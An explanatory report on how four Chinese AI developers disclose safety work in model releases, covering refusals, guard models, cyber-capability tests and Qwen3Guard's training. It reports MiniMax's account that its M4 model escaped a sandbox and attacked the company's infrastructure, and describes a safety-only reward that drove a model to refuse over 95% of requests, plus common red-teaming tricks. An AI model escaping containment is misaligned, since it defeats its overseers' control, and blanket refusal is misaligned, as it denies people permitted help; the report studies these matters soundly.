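# Safety reporting in the technical reports of Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax models

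## The four developers and the documents that accompany a model release

Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax are families of large language models, AI systems that write text and code by predicting one token (a fragment of text) after another. Four Chinese companies build them: Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and MiniMax. Each has published at least some of its models as open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them may run the model with the right software and enough hardware.

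The most substantial document released with a model is usually a technical report, a paper in which the developer explains how it built the model and how the model scores on tests. Engineers write these reports for other engineers. The reports are also one of the few places where an outsider can look for the developer's own account of safety, including what it trained the model to refuse and whether it checked how people could misuse the model.

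### The companies and their flagships

Alibaba is an e-commerce group from Hangzhou that now puts AI at the centre of its plans. Qwen is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, but Alibaba has not released the weights of its flagship, Qwen4-Max, which customers can use only through Alibaba's services. The company does release the weights of smaller models. One of them, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on 4 December 2026, as reported in Yicai's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). It has about 35 billion parameters, while the flagship has 2.4 trillion, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model, claims it beats GPT-6.1-Sol*. A safety claim that Alibaba makes for Qwen4-Max therefore need not hold for a Qwen4 model that someone runs on their own server.

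Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, makes Kimi. It released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, as Chang reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026). It released those of the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November, about two weeks after launch. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts the K3.1 Pro file at 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 after heavy compression. Anyone may download it, but even the compressed version is far too large for a home computer, so those who can run it are mostly companies, universities and others with access to a rack of AI chips.

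Zhipu goes by Z.ai outside China. Its GLM models drew wide attention in June 2026, when Shen, in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (2026), reported that GLM-5.2 had become the first Chinese model in the global top three on a major benchmark. The current flagship is GLM-5.4. Zhipu plans to publish the model's weights once it has finished its safety measures, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化* (2026). It made a similar plan for GLM-5.3 in August, with about two weeks of testing by vetted security partners before the weights were released, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Zhipu's management expects to launch GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in December, 吕 (2026) reported in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*.

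MiniMax is the name of both a company and its language models. The company was founded in 2021, makes the Hailuo AI video generator and joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, according to ABC Color's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA, diseñada para aprovechar los chips* (2026). It unveiled its flagship model, M4, on 3 December. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, after internal and third-party safety reviews.

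| Developer | Flagship | Launch | Parameters | Weights in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Closed; smaller Qwen4 models to be open |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Late October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Public |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | About 750 billion | Promised, after safety measures |
| MiniMax | M4 | 3 December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | Promised, after safety reviews |

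Only one of the four flagships is currently an open-weight model, which makes safety claims about the others harder to check. Until the weights of GLM-5.4 and M4 are released, outsiders can test those models only through the developers' own services. These services may also filter answers, so testers cannot easily tell whether the model or a filter stopped a bad one.

### What comes with a release

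A release normally begins with a launch post on the company's website, written for customers, software developers and the press. The post is largely advertising. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) is typical. It includes prices, a series of demonstrations (in one, the model designed a small computer chip in 48 hours) and a table with 35 rows of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. None of the rows measures refusals or misuse. But in the list of limitations near the end, next to a remark about user experience, Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf and advises giving it tighter instructions where that would be a problem. Many safety researchers would count that as a safety finding.

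The model card is the page that accompanies a model's weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The developer writes it for people who are about to install the model. MiniMax's card for M2.1, an older model, has commands for running the model in several programs, recommended settings, benchmark tables and a contact address, but no safety section.

The term "model card" can mislead, because some developers use it for a much longer document about risk. Moonshot's launch post for K3 uses "Claude model cards" for the documents that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, calls system cards.

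A technical report goes deeper into the engineering than either of these. MiniMax's report on M4 describes the model's architecture, including a method that reduces the memory each token uses. MiniMax posted the report on GitHub, a code-sharing site, before it released the weights. On 4 December the repository held only the paper and a notice that the weights were coming, according to *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for users of the PyTorch software. Moonshot, by contrast, promised to release K3's report together with the weights. Alibaba had published neither a technical report nor a model card for Qwen4-Max by late November, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). TecAdmin is a small technology blog, so its post is weak evidence that neither document existed, and Alibaba may have published something since.

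In a technical report, the developer chooses the tests, runs them and often marks them too. The Korean post ranks M4 first among open-weight models on 27 of the 30 benchmarks in MiniMax's comparison table, then lists places where the comparison is uneven. On one coding benchmark, M4's score is automatic while its rivals' scores come from human votes. On two finance benchmarks, another MiniMax model marked the answers. These benchmarks measure performance, not safety, but who marked the answers and whether every model took the same test matter just as much for safety scores in the same kind of paper.

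A release also comes with a licence, which sets the legal terms for building on the model. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller sibling of GLM-5.3, under the MIT licence. Both are standard software licences that let people use, change and redistribute the material with few conditions. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, with two conditions described in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Both conditions concern money and credit. Even a licence that forbade harmful uses would do little to stop someone willing to break it.

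A system card has a different purpose from all of these, which is to describe a model's risks, the tests the developer ran for them and the safeguards it applied at release. Safety and evaluation staff write it, mainly for outside researchers, regulators and customers who must decide whether they can trust the model with something important. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their major models.

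### What a model will say and what it could do

"Safety" in these documents can mean two things, and readers can easily mistake a good score on one for evidence about the other.

Testers assess content safety by giving a model harmful requests and judging what it says or refuses to say. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model that did not refuse could materially help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or could do serious damage while acting on its own.

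Questions about locks can test either content safety or capability. A content-safety question might be "My neighbour is on holiday. How do I get through his front door without a key?" The tester marks whether the model declines, or perhaps suggests phoning the neighbour. A capability question might be "What has to line up inside a pin-tumbler lock before the cylinder can turn?" The answer, found in any encyclopaedia, is the gaps between the upper and lower pins, and the tester marks only whether the model gets it right.

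A model that declines the first question but answers the second correctly still has knowledge about locks, and someone who gets past its refusals can obtain it. Another model might answer the first question with complete nonsense, which fails the content-safety test but is no use to a burglar. A content-safety score, whether perfect or poor, therefore does not show whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

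Real capability tests usually require much more than answering quiz questions. The CyberGym benchmark, for example, requires a model to find weaknesses in source code and confirm them by triggering errors. Testers also try to stop the model from refusing first, since a model that declines a task doesn't show whether it could do it. When American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 on a similar benchmark in July, the proprietary models in the comparison ran with their safeguards off.

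MiniMax has described a model acting on its own. According to the company, as reported by Mediasat, M4 found many unknown flaws in open-source software during development. It then chained several of them together, escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and attacked MiniMax's infrastructure. A content-safety benchmark would not have detected this behaviour, because it didn't depend on anyone asking for offensive content. MiniMax says it has reduced some of the public version's cyber abilities and will offer a separate Cyber edition to security research institutions that meet its requirements.

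Developers can act on either side of the distinction. Moonshot acted on capability by removing cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, but the reduction was modest. Metro Libre reports that on the company's own test of hard cybersecurity problems, the public version, which people can download, solves 81% and the unrestricted version 90.5%. Alibaba appears to have acted on both sides with Qwen4-Max. Mint, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the company filtered training data to remove offensive cyber skills and added protections in later training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

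### Post-training, refusals and filters

That later training is called post-training. In pre-training, which comes first, a model learns to continue text by training on a vast collection of writing. At that stage it will continue almost anything, including a request for something harmful. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems, use tools and refuse some requests.

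Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For M4, MiniMax used 20% as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, and its *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the main source of the model's gains.

Post-training can also make a model more dangerous. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 by further post-training alone. The score on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on hardened software, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, more than the company had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A long chapter on post-training in a technical report may thus contain nothing about safety.

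A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train models to refuse by using examples of good refusals and by rewarding the model for declining harmful requests. The resulting behavior is spread through the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Someone who has the weights can weaken this behavior by training the model further.

Red-teaming means testing a model as an attacker would, with prompts designed to make it misbehave. If the model declines the question about the neighbour's door, the tester might ask for a scene from a crime novel in which a locksmith explains the job, put the question in another language, or split it into several innocent-looking parts.

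A guard model is a separate model that classifies the user's prompt, the main model's answer, or both as safe or unsafe. The service can then block whatever the guard model marks as unsafe, even if the main model would not refuse the request.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can place such a filter between the model and the user. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the model, which runs without a filter unless that person installs one.

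## Finding every safety statement in a release

Developers spread safety statements across the documents that come with a release, and the most specific one is not always in the technical report. Moonshot explained in a launch post how it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Z.ai made the use of GLM-5.3 subject to a condition about security reviews. Someone who read only the technical reports would miss both, so a search has to start by gathering all the documents in a release.

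### Collecting the documents

The model's Hugging Face page is a good place to start because it links to the licence, the files and often a paper. That paper may be about a different model. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3, for example, links to the technical report for GLM-5 on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. The first four digits of an arXiv number give the year and month of posting, which for this report is February 2026, six months before GLM-5.3 came out in August. Unless Z.ai has revised the report since then, it can't contain any test of GLM-5.3.

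The same page lists a licence specific to GLM-5.3. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), some companies that sell hosted access to GLM-5.3 must pass a security review by Z.ai once their revenue exceeds a set threshold. The condition covers large hosting companies, so it would not affect a hacker running the model on a private server.

Launch posts can be harder to find than papers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* has a tag meant to keep it out of search results, so a web search may turn up only news articles about the post. Looking on the company's own website is more reliable. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the post as mostly a list of benchmark gains but finds one section unusual for a launch. In it, Moonshot explains how it measured the model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and then deliberately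 reduced that ability.

Searching only arXiv can also miss a technical report. Moonshot put the Kimi K3 report on GitHub, as reported in The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), and MiniMax put the M4 report there too.

Developers rarely publish all of a release's documents on the same day. Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July and released the report and weights near the end of the month. MiniMax launched M3.1 Flash on 19 October and released its weights four days later, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). A model card usually comes with the weights, so anyone who searches on launch day should search again once the weights are out.

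### Searching the text

A search can start with headings in the contents list that contain "safety", "responsibility", "risk" or "limitations". "Alignment" is a less reliable sign, because engineers also use the word for training a model to follow instructions and suit users' tastes. A report with none of these headings may still mention safety in passages about training data or rewards.

The next step is to search the full text, including the appendices, for "safety", "harm", "refusal", "red team", "risk", "biological", "cyber" and "misuse". Shortened forms catch more, as "refus" finds both "refuse" and "refusal". It also helps to try "red team" with and without a hyphen. Short terms also produce false hits. On a Hugging Face page, "safe" matches Safetensors, a file format for weights, and "harm" matches "pharmacy".

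A text search misses safety scores shown in images, so someone has to look at the charts too. Moonshot's post on K3.1 Pro, for example, presents its main results, from 14 evaluations, as an image.

For each genuine hit, the reader should note whether the sentence describes a training step ("We filtered harmful text"), a test result ("the model refused 95% of harmful requests") or neither ("we are committed to responsible AI"). Copying down the exact name of the model the developer tested also helps, because a result may not hold for the same model after further training. K3.1 Pro, for instance, is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so a refusal score for K3 would be weak evidence of how K3.1 Pro behaves.

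### Checking versions and separate papers

ArXiv lists a paper's earlier versions under "Submission history". Developers can add or remove a safety section in a later version, so the same searches are worth running on each one. Hugging Face and GitHub keep similar histories for the model cards and reports stored there. Launch posts usually have no public history, but the Internet Archive may have saved an older copy. It helps to note the version number or date of each copy searched.

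Developers publish some safety work in separate papers, such as Alibaba's report on its guard model, Qwen3Guard. Readers can look for these papers by searching for the developer's name with "guard", "safety" or "red-teaming", then checking its research page. The research menu on Moonshot's website lists ten posts, none with "safety" in the title, but these are only a selection, and the full list linked from the menu may include safety work.

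### What each release contains

The table covers only the developers' own documents, not tests by others, such as the government institutes that examined Kimi K3. "Unknown" means the contents have not been checked, not that the developer omitted the subject. Most of the older technical reports are free to download, so readers can use the steps above to fill in those cells.

| Release | Date | Kind of document | Safety heading | Content-safety results | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
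|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alibaba** | | | | | |
| Qwen2, Qwen2.5 | 2024 | Technical reports | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | Technical report | Unknown; training data has "safety" labels | Unknown | Unknown |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Launch post | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Qwen 3.8 | July 2026 | Preview announcement | Unknown | None at preview | None at preview |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Launch announcement | Unknown; safeguards claimed | Unknown | Unknown |
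| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 4 December 2026 | Model card | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Moonshot AI** | | | | | |
| Kimi k1.5, K2 | 2025 | Technical reports | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kimi K2.5 | Early 2026 | Technical report | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Launch post | No separate section; one warning under limitations | None in the benchmark table | None in the benchmark table |
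| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Technical report | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Late October 2026 | Launch post | Section on reduced exploit-writing | Unknown | Yes, cyber |
| **Zhipu (Z.ai)** | | | | | |
| GLM-4 | 2024 | Technical report | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | Technical report | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Technical report | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
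| GLM-5.2 | By June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Launch material; model card | Unknown; security review for some hosts | Unknown | Yes, cyber |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | Launch announcement | Unknown; safety measures promised | Unknown | Unknown |
| **MiniMax** | | | | | |
| MiniMax-01, M1 | 2025 | Technical reports | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| M2 series | 2025–2026 | Model card for M2.1 | None in that card | Unknown | Unknown |
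| M3 | 2026 | Launch post | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| M3.1 Flash | 19 October 2026 | Launch post | Unknown | Unknown | Cyber score, presented as performance |
| M4 | 3 December 2026 | Launch post; technical report | Unknown | Unknown | Account of hacking during development |

The table has too many unknown cells for 2024 and 2025 to show whether technical reports have devoted more or less space to safety over time. It shows more about the second half of 2026.

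All four entries with something in the last column are about cyberattacks. None is a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Alibaba reportedly trained Qwen4-Max to resist such misuse, but without a published result, outsiders can't tell how well this safeguard works. The unknown reports may still contain biological tests.

MiniMax changed how it presented hacking ability within about six weeks. In October, it advertised M3.1 Flash as a "generational leap" in several areas, including cybersecurity. The model scored 82% on CyberGym, and the company's own experts praised its penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and its analysis of malicious code, according to ITHome's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash 上线*. In December, MiniMax treated similar abilities in M4 as a risk. M4 had broken several peer-reviewed encryption schemes for which nobody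 had published an attack, according to Mediasat. It had also escaped its sandbox, and MiniMax reduced some of the public version's abilities. M4 is much larger than M3.1 Flash, so MiniMax may have reacted to what M4 did without changing its general policy.

The other developers differ in how much they disclose. Moonshot gave the most useful kind of figures for K3.1 Pro, scores with and without its safety measures. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai mostly described its procedure, two weeks of testing before the weights were released. It also published cyber scores, but IlSoftware.it points out that they come from Z.ai's own evaluation. For Qwen4-Max, most of the public record is general claims in the press. Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026), which reprints a news agency's story, has one sentence saying that Alibaba strengthened safety and security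 measures in its latest models. Mint's account of filtered training data is more specific but also includes no test results.

For several of the newest models, the main source is a launch post or announcement, which may not cover safety at all. The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5* lists categories from the model's comparison table, such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, none of them safety. A post without a technical report can still contain a real safety test, such as the one in Moonshot's section on exploits.

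### A worked example: Qwen3

Qwen3 is an example of how to judge a passage that the search finds. In December 2025, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published an edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose. Each indicator is a question scored one or zero. The researchers scored Alibaba mainly from the Qwen3 technical report, and CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes the passages behind each score.

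A search of the Qwen3 report for "safety" finds a passage on training data. Alibaba built a system that labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety. Alibaba says the labels helped it filter and combine the data. The passage doesn't include an explanation of what counted as unsafe or how much unsafe text Alibaba removed, if any. Because it covers only training data, it isn't evidence of what the finished model refuses.

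The Stanford researchers quoted this passage under three indicators, which cover the methods a developer uses to process its data, what each method is for and how it is carried out. Alibaba scored zero on all three. The researchers accepted that the company describes some processing, but found the details missing. Their examples of an adequate purpose include "removes toxic data". Alibaba would probably have earned the point for purpose if it had stated one that clearly for each of its methods.

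| Indicator | Alibaba's score |
|---|---|
| Data processing methods | 0 |
| Purpose of data processing | 0 |
| Data processing techniques | 0 |
| Sources of synthetic data | 1 |
| Purpose of synthetic data | 1 |
| Size of the data | 1 |

The first sixteen indicators concern data, and Alibaba earned a point on only three of them. It disclosed which of its older models had written training text for Qwen3 and the total amount of data. It disclosed much less about where the rest of the data came from and how the company cleaned it.

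Readers also need the researchers' explanations to interpret the Index's scores on risks and mitigations, because each score only summarizes someone's reading. A zero can mean that Alibaba wrote nothing on the subject or that it wrote something too vague, and only the explanation shows which. The scores also measure disclosure rather than good conduct, so a developer can earn the point on the pay and working conditions of the people who label data by admitting that it does not know them.

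As well as the technical report, the researchers read the privacy policy for Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chatbot, under which the company may use "de-identified user content" to improve its AI models. Someone who read only the report would not have known about the chatbot. Alibaba still scored zero on this item because it did not disclose which of its other products supply data.

Searching the Index by keyword can also mislead, because below each score is an invented example of an answer that would earn the point. One example mentions removing child sexual abuse material from training data, and another mentions protecting workers from "toxic or unsafe content". A hasty reader could easily mistake these for descriptions of what Alibaba does.

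### Mistakes to avoid

A developer may have run a test even if its report doesn't mention one. The Stanford researchers found nothing about licensed training data in Alibaba's documents, but they did find signs of a licensing deal with China Media Group, the state broadcaster. Alibaba could likewise have run a safety test and left it out of the report. If a full search finds no biological test, an accurate note would be "the Qwen3 report contains no biological test", not "Alibaba did not test Qwen3 for biological risks". The omission still matters, because without a published result, nobody outside the company has a reason to believe that the model passed.

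Another mistake is to rely on an early account after the facts have changed. When Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 in July, it had published no benchmark results and promised the weights "soon", according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8*. Anyone writing in December should check whether this is still true before repeating it. Maier wrote on 26 October that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures for K3.1 Pro because the weights were not out. Moonshot released the weights nine days later.

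A summary can mislead even when it is accurate. The Indian Express headline *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* might suggest that K3.1 Pro is worse at hacking than K3. Moonshot made the downloadable model less dangerous than it might have been, but the article explains further down that K3.1 Pro still outperformed K3 at hacking.

Summaries also reflect their writers' interests. Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* covers M4 as a Chinese hardware story, and the figure it takes from the technical report is 1,589 tokens per second on a Huawei chip. Mediasat's article covers the hacking but does not make clear whether MiniMax described it in the technical report or elsewhere, so readers need the original documents to find out.

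Translation can make a statement about security look like one about safety, because the Chinese word 安全 (ānquán) can mean either. ITHome's article on M3.1 Flash mentions an assessment by MiniMax's internal 安全 experts. A translation program could easily call them "safety experts", which would make the assessment look like a safety review. The surrounding text is about finding software flaws and reverse-engineering malware, so these are security experts assessing how well the model does security work.

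## Judging what the reports say about safety training

Most passages on safety training describe a method, such as the data a developer collected or the answers it rewarded. These descriptions are evidence of effort, but to show that the training worked, a developer has to measure the released model, ideally against the same measurement from before the training. MiniMax, Alibaba and Zhipu have all described methods. The clearest before-and-after figures come from a separate Alibaba paper and cover one small model.

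Many of these methods depend on a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The developer usually trains it on pairs of answers where a person or another model has picked the better one. A reader therefore needs to know who decided which answers were harmful, and how much harm counted when the more harmful answer was also the more useful one.

### Harmlessness as one criterion among several

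The "Safety Alignment" section of *MiniMax-01* (2025) covers MiniMax-Text-01, a language model from early 2025. MiniMax wrote prompts for specific categories of harm with help from safety experts, and took real users' questions from web documents. It also gave typical red-team prompts to an early version of the model and had it write similar ones. To get good answers to all these prompts, MiniMax used a reward model based on detailed safety rules, which also covered helpfulness so that MiniMax-Text-01 would not refuse without good reason.

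Throughout post-training, MiniMax scored answers for correctness, truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness. An early version of MiniMax-Text-01 scored the answers for harmlessness, following instructions that MiniMax had checked against human judgements. This approach comes from Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model judges answers against written principles. MiniMax trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring answers. It also paired the best answer to a prompt with the worst and trained the model to prefer the best, a technique called direct preference optimization.

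This is a plausible way to make a model safer. But the section leaves out the safety rules, the number of safety prompts and how much weight harmlessness was given against helpfulness. Without the rules, a reader can't tell how MiniMax taught the model to respond when, for example, a user asks how many painkillers would be dangerous for a small child. The user might be a worried parent who needs the answer quickly, but could also be someone with bad intentions. And if the early version that did the scoring failed to recognise some kind of harm, the final version may never have learned to avoid it.

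MiniMax writes that the resulting system shows "robust protection against potential misuse", but the section gives no figures. Elsewhere, the report gives one score from MiniMax's own safety benchmark and compares it with rival models' scores, but not with the model's own score before safety training.

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives more detail on what labellers looked for. Alibaba lists six criteria: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and "debiasing" (avoiding bias over such things as gender, race, nationality and politics). Harmlessness means avoiding content that could lead to illegal, immoral or harmful behaviour. People and automated systems compared pairs of answers, and a reward model learned from their choices. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 wrote eight answers to each query and the reward model scored them.

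A comparison between two answers records only which one the labeller preferred. If one answer was helpful but risky and the other was safe but useless, the labeller had to decide whether helpfulness or safety mattered more, and Alibaba does not explain how. It also doesn't say how many of the queries were harmful requests. If there were few, the harmlessness criterion would rarely have affected the outcome, because two answers to a question about fractions are usually equally harmless. Before this stage, Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on more than a million example answers. It lists nine areas that it worked on in that earlier training, including mathematics, coding and long texts, but safety is not one of them.

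Zhipu's *GLM-4.5* (2025) has even less detail. Annotators compared answers on several dimensions, including safety, and a reward model learned from their preferences. Zhipu used about 5,000 prompts in 139 narrow categories, but the report does not name the categories, so it is unclear how many, if any, concerned safety.

Zhipu put more effort into stopping GLM-4.5 from mixing languages, repeating itself and making formatting mistakes. These faults often appeared in less than 1% of its answers, so ordinary training would rarely catch them. Zhipu therefore collected prompts that were likely to trigger the faults and penalised the model when it made them. The same reasoning applies to harmful answers, which are also rare in everyday use, but Zhipu's account of reinforcement learning includes no similar set of harmful prompts.

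Zhipu also gives scores for GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. Readers can't tell from the score Zhipu measured for K2 how Moonshot trained the model, so they need Moonshot's own report to learn about its safety training.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which Alibaba published five months after its Qwen2.5 report, omits harmlessness from the corresponding list. Alibaba rewarded Qwen3 on more than 20 tasks meant to improve five abilities: following instructions, keeping to a format, matching users' preferences, using tools and handling specialised jobs. It describes matching preferences in terms of helpfulness, engagement and style, rather than safety. Safety may still have influenced the rewards, since one of the reward models learned from human preferences and people may have marked down harmful answers.

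Alibaba trained the six smaller Qwen3 models by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, instead of putting each through this stage separately. This took about a tenth of the computing time. If a small model such as Qwen3-4B tends to refuse harmful requests, it probably learned this largely from the larger model.

### How Qwen3Guard works

Alibaba published much more about safety later that year, in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models in three sizes, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and supports 119 languages and dialects.

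The guard labels text as unsafe if it is harmful in most situations, safe if it is harmless in most, and controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or on whose rules apply. For example, a sex scene from a novel might be fine on a publisher's website but not in a homework app. A company can run the guard in strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts it as safe.

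The guard also classifies the type of harm. Eight categories, including violence, self-harm, personal information and copyright, apply to both prompts and answers. A ninth, for prompts only, covers jailbreaks, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. One of the eight is "politically sensitive topics", which Alibaba defines as deliberately creating or spreading false information about government actions, historical events or public figures.

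Qwen3Guard-Gen, the version for complete texts, is a Qwen3 model that Alibaba trained further to classify. It receives the conversation and the safety policy, then writes a label and a category. When it classifies an answer, it also outputs whether the main model refused.

Alibaba trained its guard model on more than 1.19 million examples, about 41% of them prompts and 59% answers. People labelled some, and models generated others. Alibaba paired harmful prompts with harmless ones in similar words, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard model would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Finished models rarely write unsafe answers, so Alibaba got those from models that had only been pre-trained. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and their votes closely matched human labels on a small test set.

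Few of the examples were controversial, so Alibaba had to find more. It split the data in half and trained two guard models on one half, one strict and one lenient. Both judged the other half, and Alibaba labeled a text controversial if they disagreed. It then swapped the halves and repeated this. The label therefore marks texts whose verdict changed with the mix of training examples, rather than texts that people disagreed about.

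The report describes that mix in two conflicting ways. In one description, adding safe examples makes a guard more lenient, but in the other, it produces the strict guard. Anyone trying to reproduce the step would have to work out which description is right.

Qwen3Guard-Stream checks an answer while the main model is still writing it. Chatbots usually display text as they produce it, so a guard that checks only finished answers may catch a harmful one after the user has read it. Qwen3Guard-Stream checks the user's prompt first, then each new token. It flags an answer only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, which reduces false alarms.

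To train this version, Alibaba needed to know where the harmful part of an answer begins. It cut each unsafe answer off after every token and had several models continue from there. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, it flagged that token. A harmless opening such as "First, you will need" could be flagged because of what tends to follow it, so Alibaba also had a large Qwen3 model assess the text up to that token alone. The first token to fail both checks marked the start of the harmful part.

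### Qwen3Guard's test results

Alibaba scored the guards with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flagged. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A guard with 90% precision and 60% recall would score 72 out of 100.

| Test | Qwen3Guard-Gen, largest size | Best rival |
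|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0 | 87.0 |
| English answers | 83.9 | 79.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1 | 68.4 |
| Chinese answers | 87.1 | 63.0 |

These averages overstate how well Qwen3Guard compares with its rivals. For each benchmark, Alibaba counted whichever of the strict and loose modes scored better, while each rival had a single score. Alibaba's reason is that the benchmarks disagree about what is harmful, so no single mode suits them all. But a company using the guard has to choose a mode before it knows the right answers. With either mode used throughout, the guard averages about 86 on English prompts, slightly below the best rival, but still leads on English answers.

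Much of Qwen3Guard's lead on Chinese prompts comes from Alibaba's own benchmark on politically sensitive topics, where it scored 88.6 and the best rival scored 48.3. The rivals' developers may not have trained their guards for this category at all. The gap is much smaller on the other two sets of Chinese prompts.

The guard's streaming version scored about two points lower on average than its version for complete texts. Alibaba also tested how quickly the streaming version detected harm, using 813 answers in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. In about 86% of them, the guard's first flag fell in that sentence. It did less well when the main model wrote out its reasoning before answering, flagging the harm within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

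### Using the guard to train Qwen3-4B-SafeRL

A guard model's verdicts can also serve as rewards for training another model. Alibaba tried this on Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, using both direct and disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each request. Alibaba dropped the requests whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because the model learns by comparing better answers with worse ones.

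Alibaba first tried rewarding safety alone. An answer earned 1 if Qwen3Guard judged both the reasoning and the final reply safe, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, "I can't help with that" always earns 1, while a careful, useful answer might be judged unsafe and earn 0. Refusing everything is therefore the surest way to score well, and the training led the model to refuse more than 95% of requests in Alibaba's test.

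The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score from another model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

| What the model wrote | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning or an unsafe answer | The helpfulness score or −10, whichever is lower |
| A refusal | The helpfulness score or −5, whichever is lower |
| Anything else | The helpfulness score |

If three answers each had a helpfulness score of 2, the unsafe one would earn −10, the refusal −5 and the safe, useful one 2. A refusal still earns more than an unsafe answer, but it no longer earns full marks. If someone asks how to get through a neighbour's front door, suggesting calling the neighbour would usually earn more than a flat refusal.

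A copy of the model card on the website of FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers, describes the penalty as one for "unnecessary refusals", but the formula penalises every refusal. Since all the training requests were harmful, the model learned to avoid flat refusals even where many people would want one. The formula also leaves unclear whether a controversial answer counts as unsafe.

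Alibaba tested the results on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, also from WildJailbreak. As judges, it used a large Qwen3 model and WildGuard, a guard model from other developers. It did not use Qwen3Guard because the model being tested might have learned to exploit that guard's mistakes. It ran each test with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning first. All the figures are percentages.

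| Measure | Before | Safety-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
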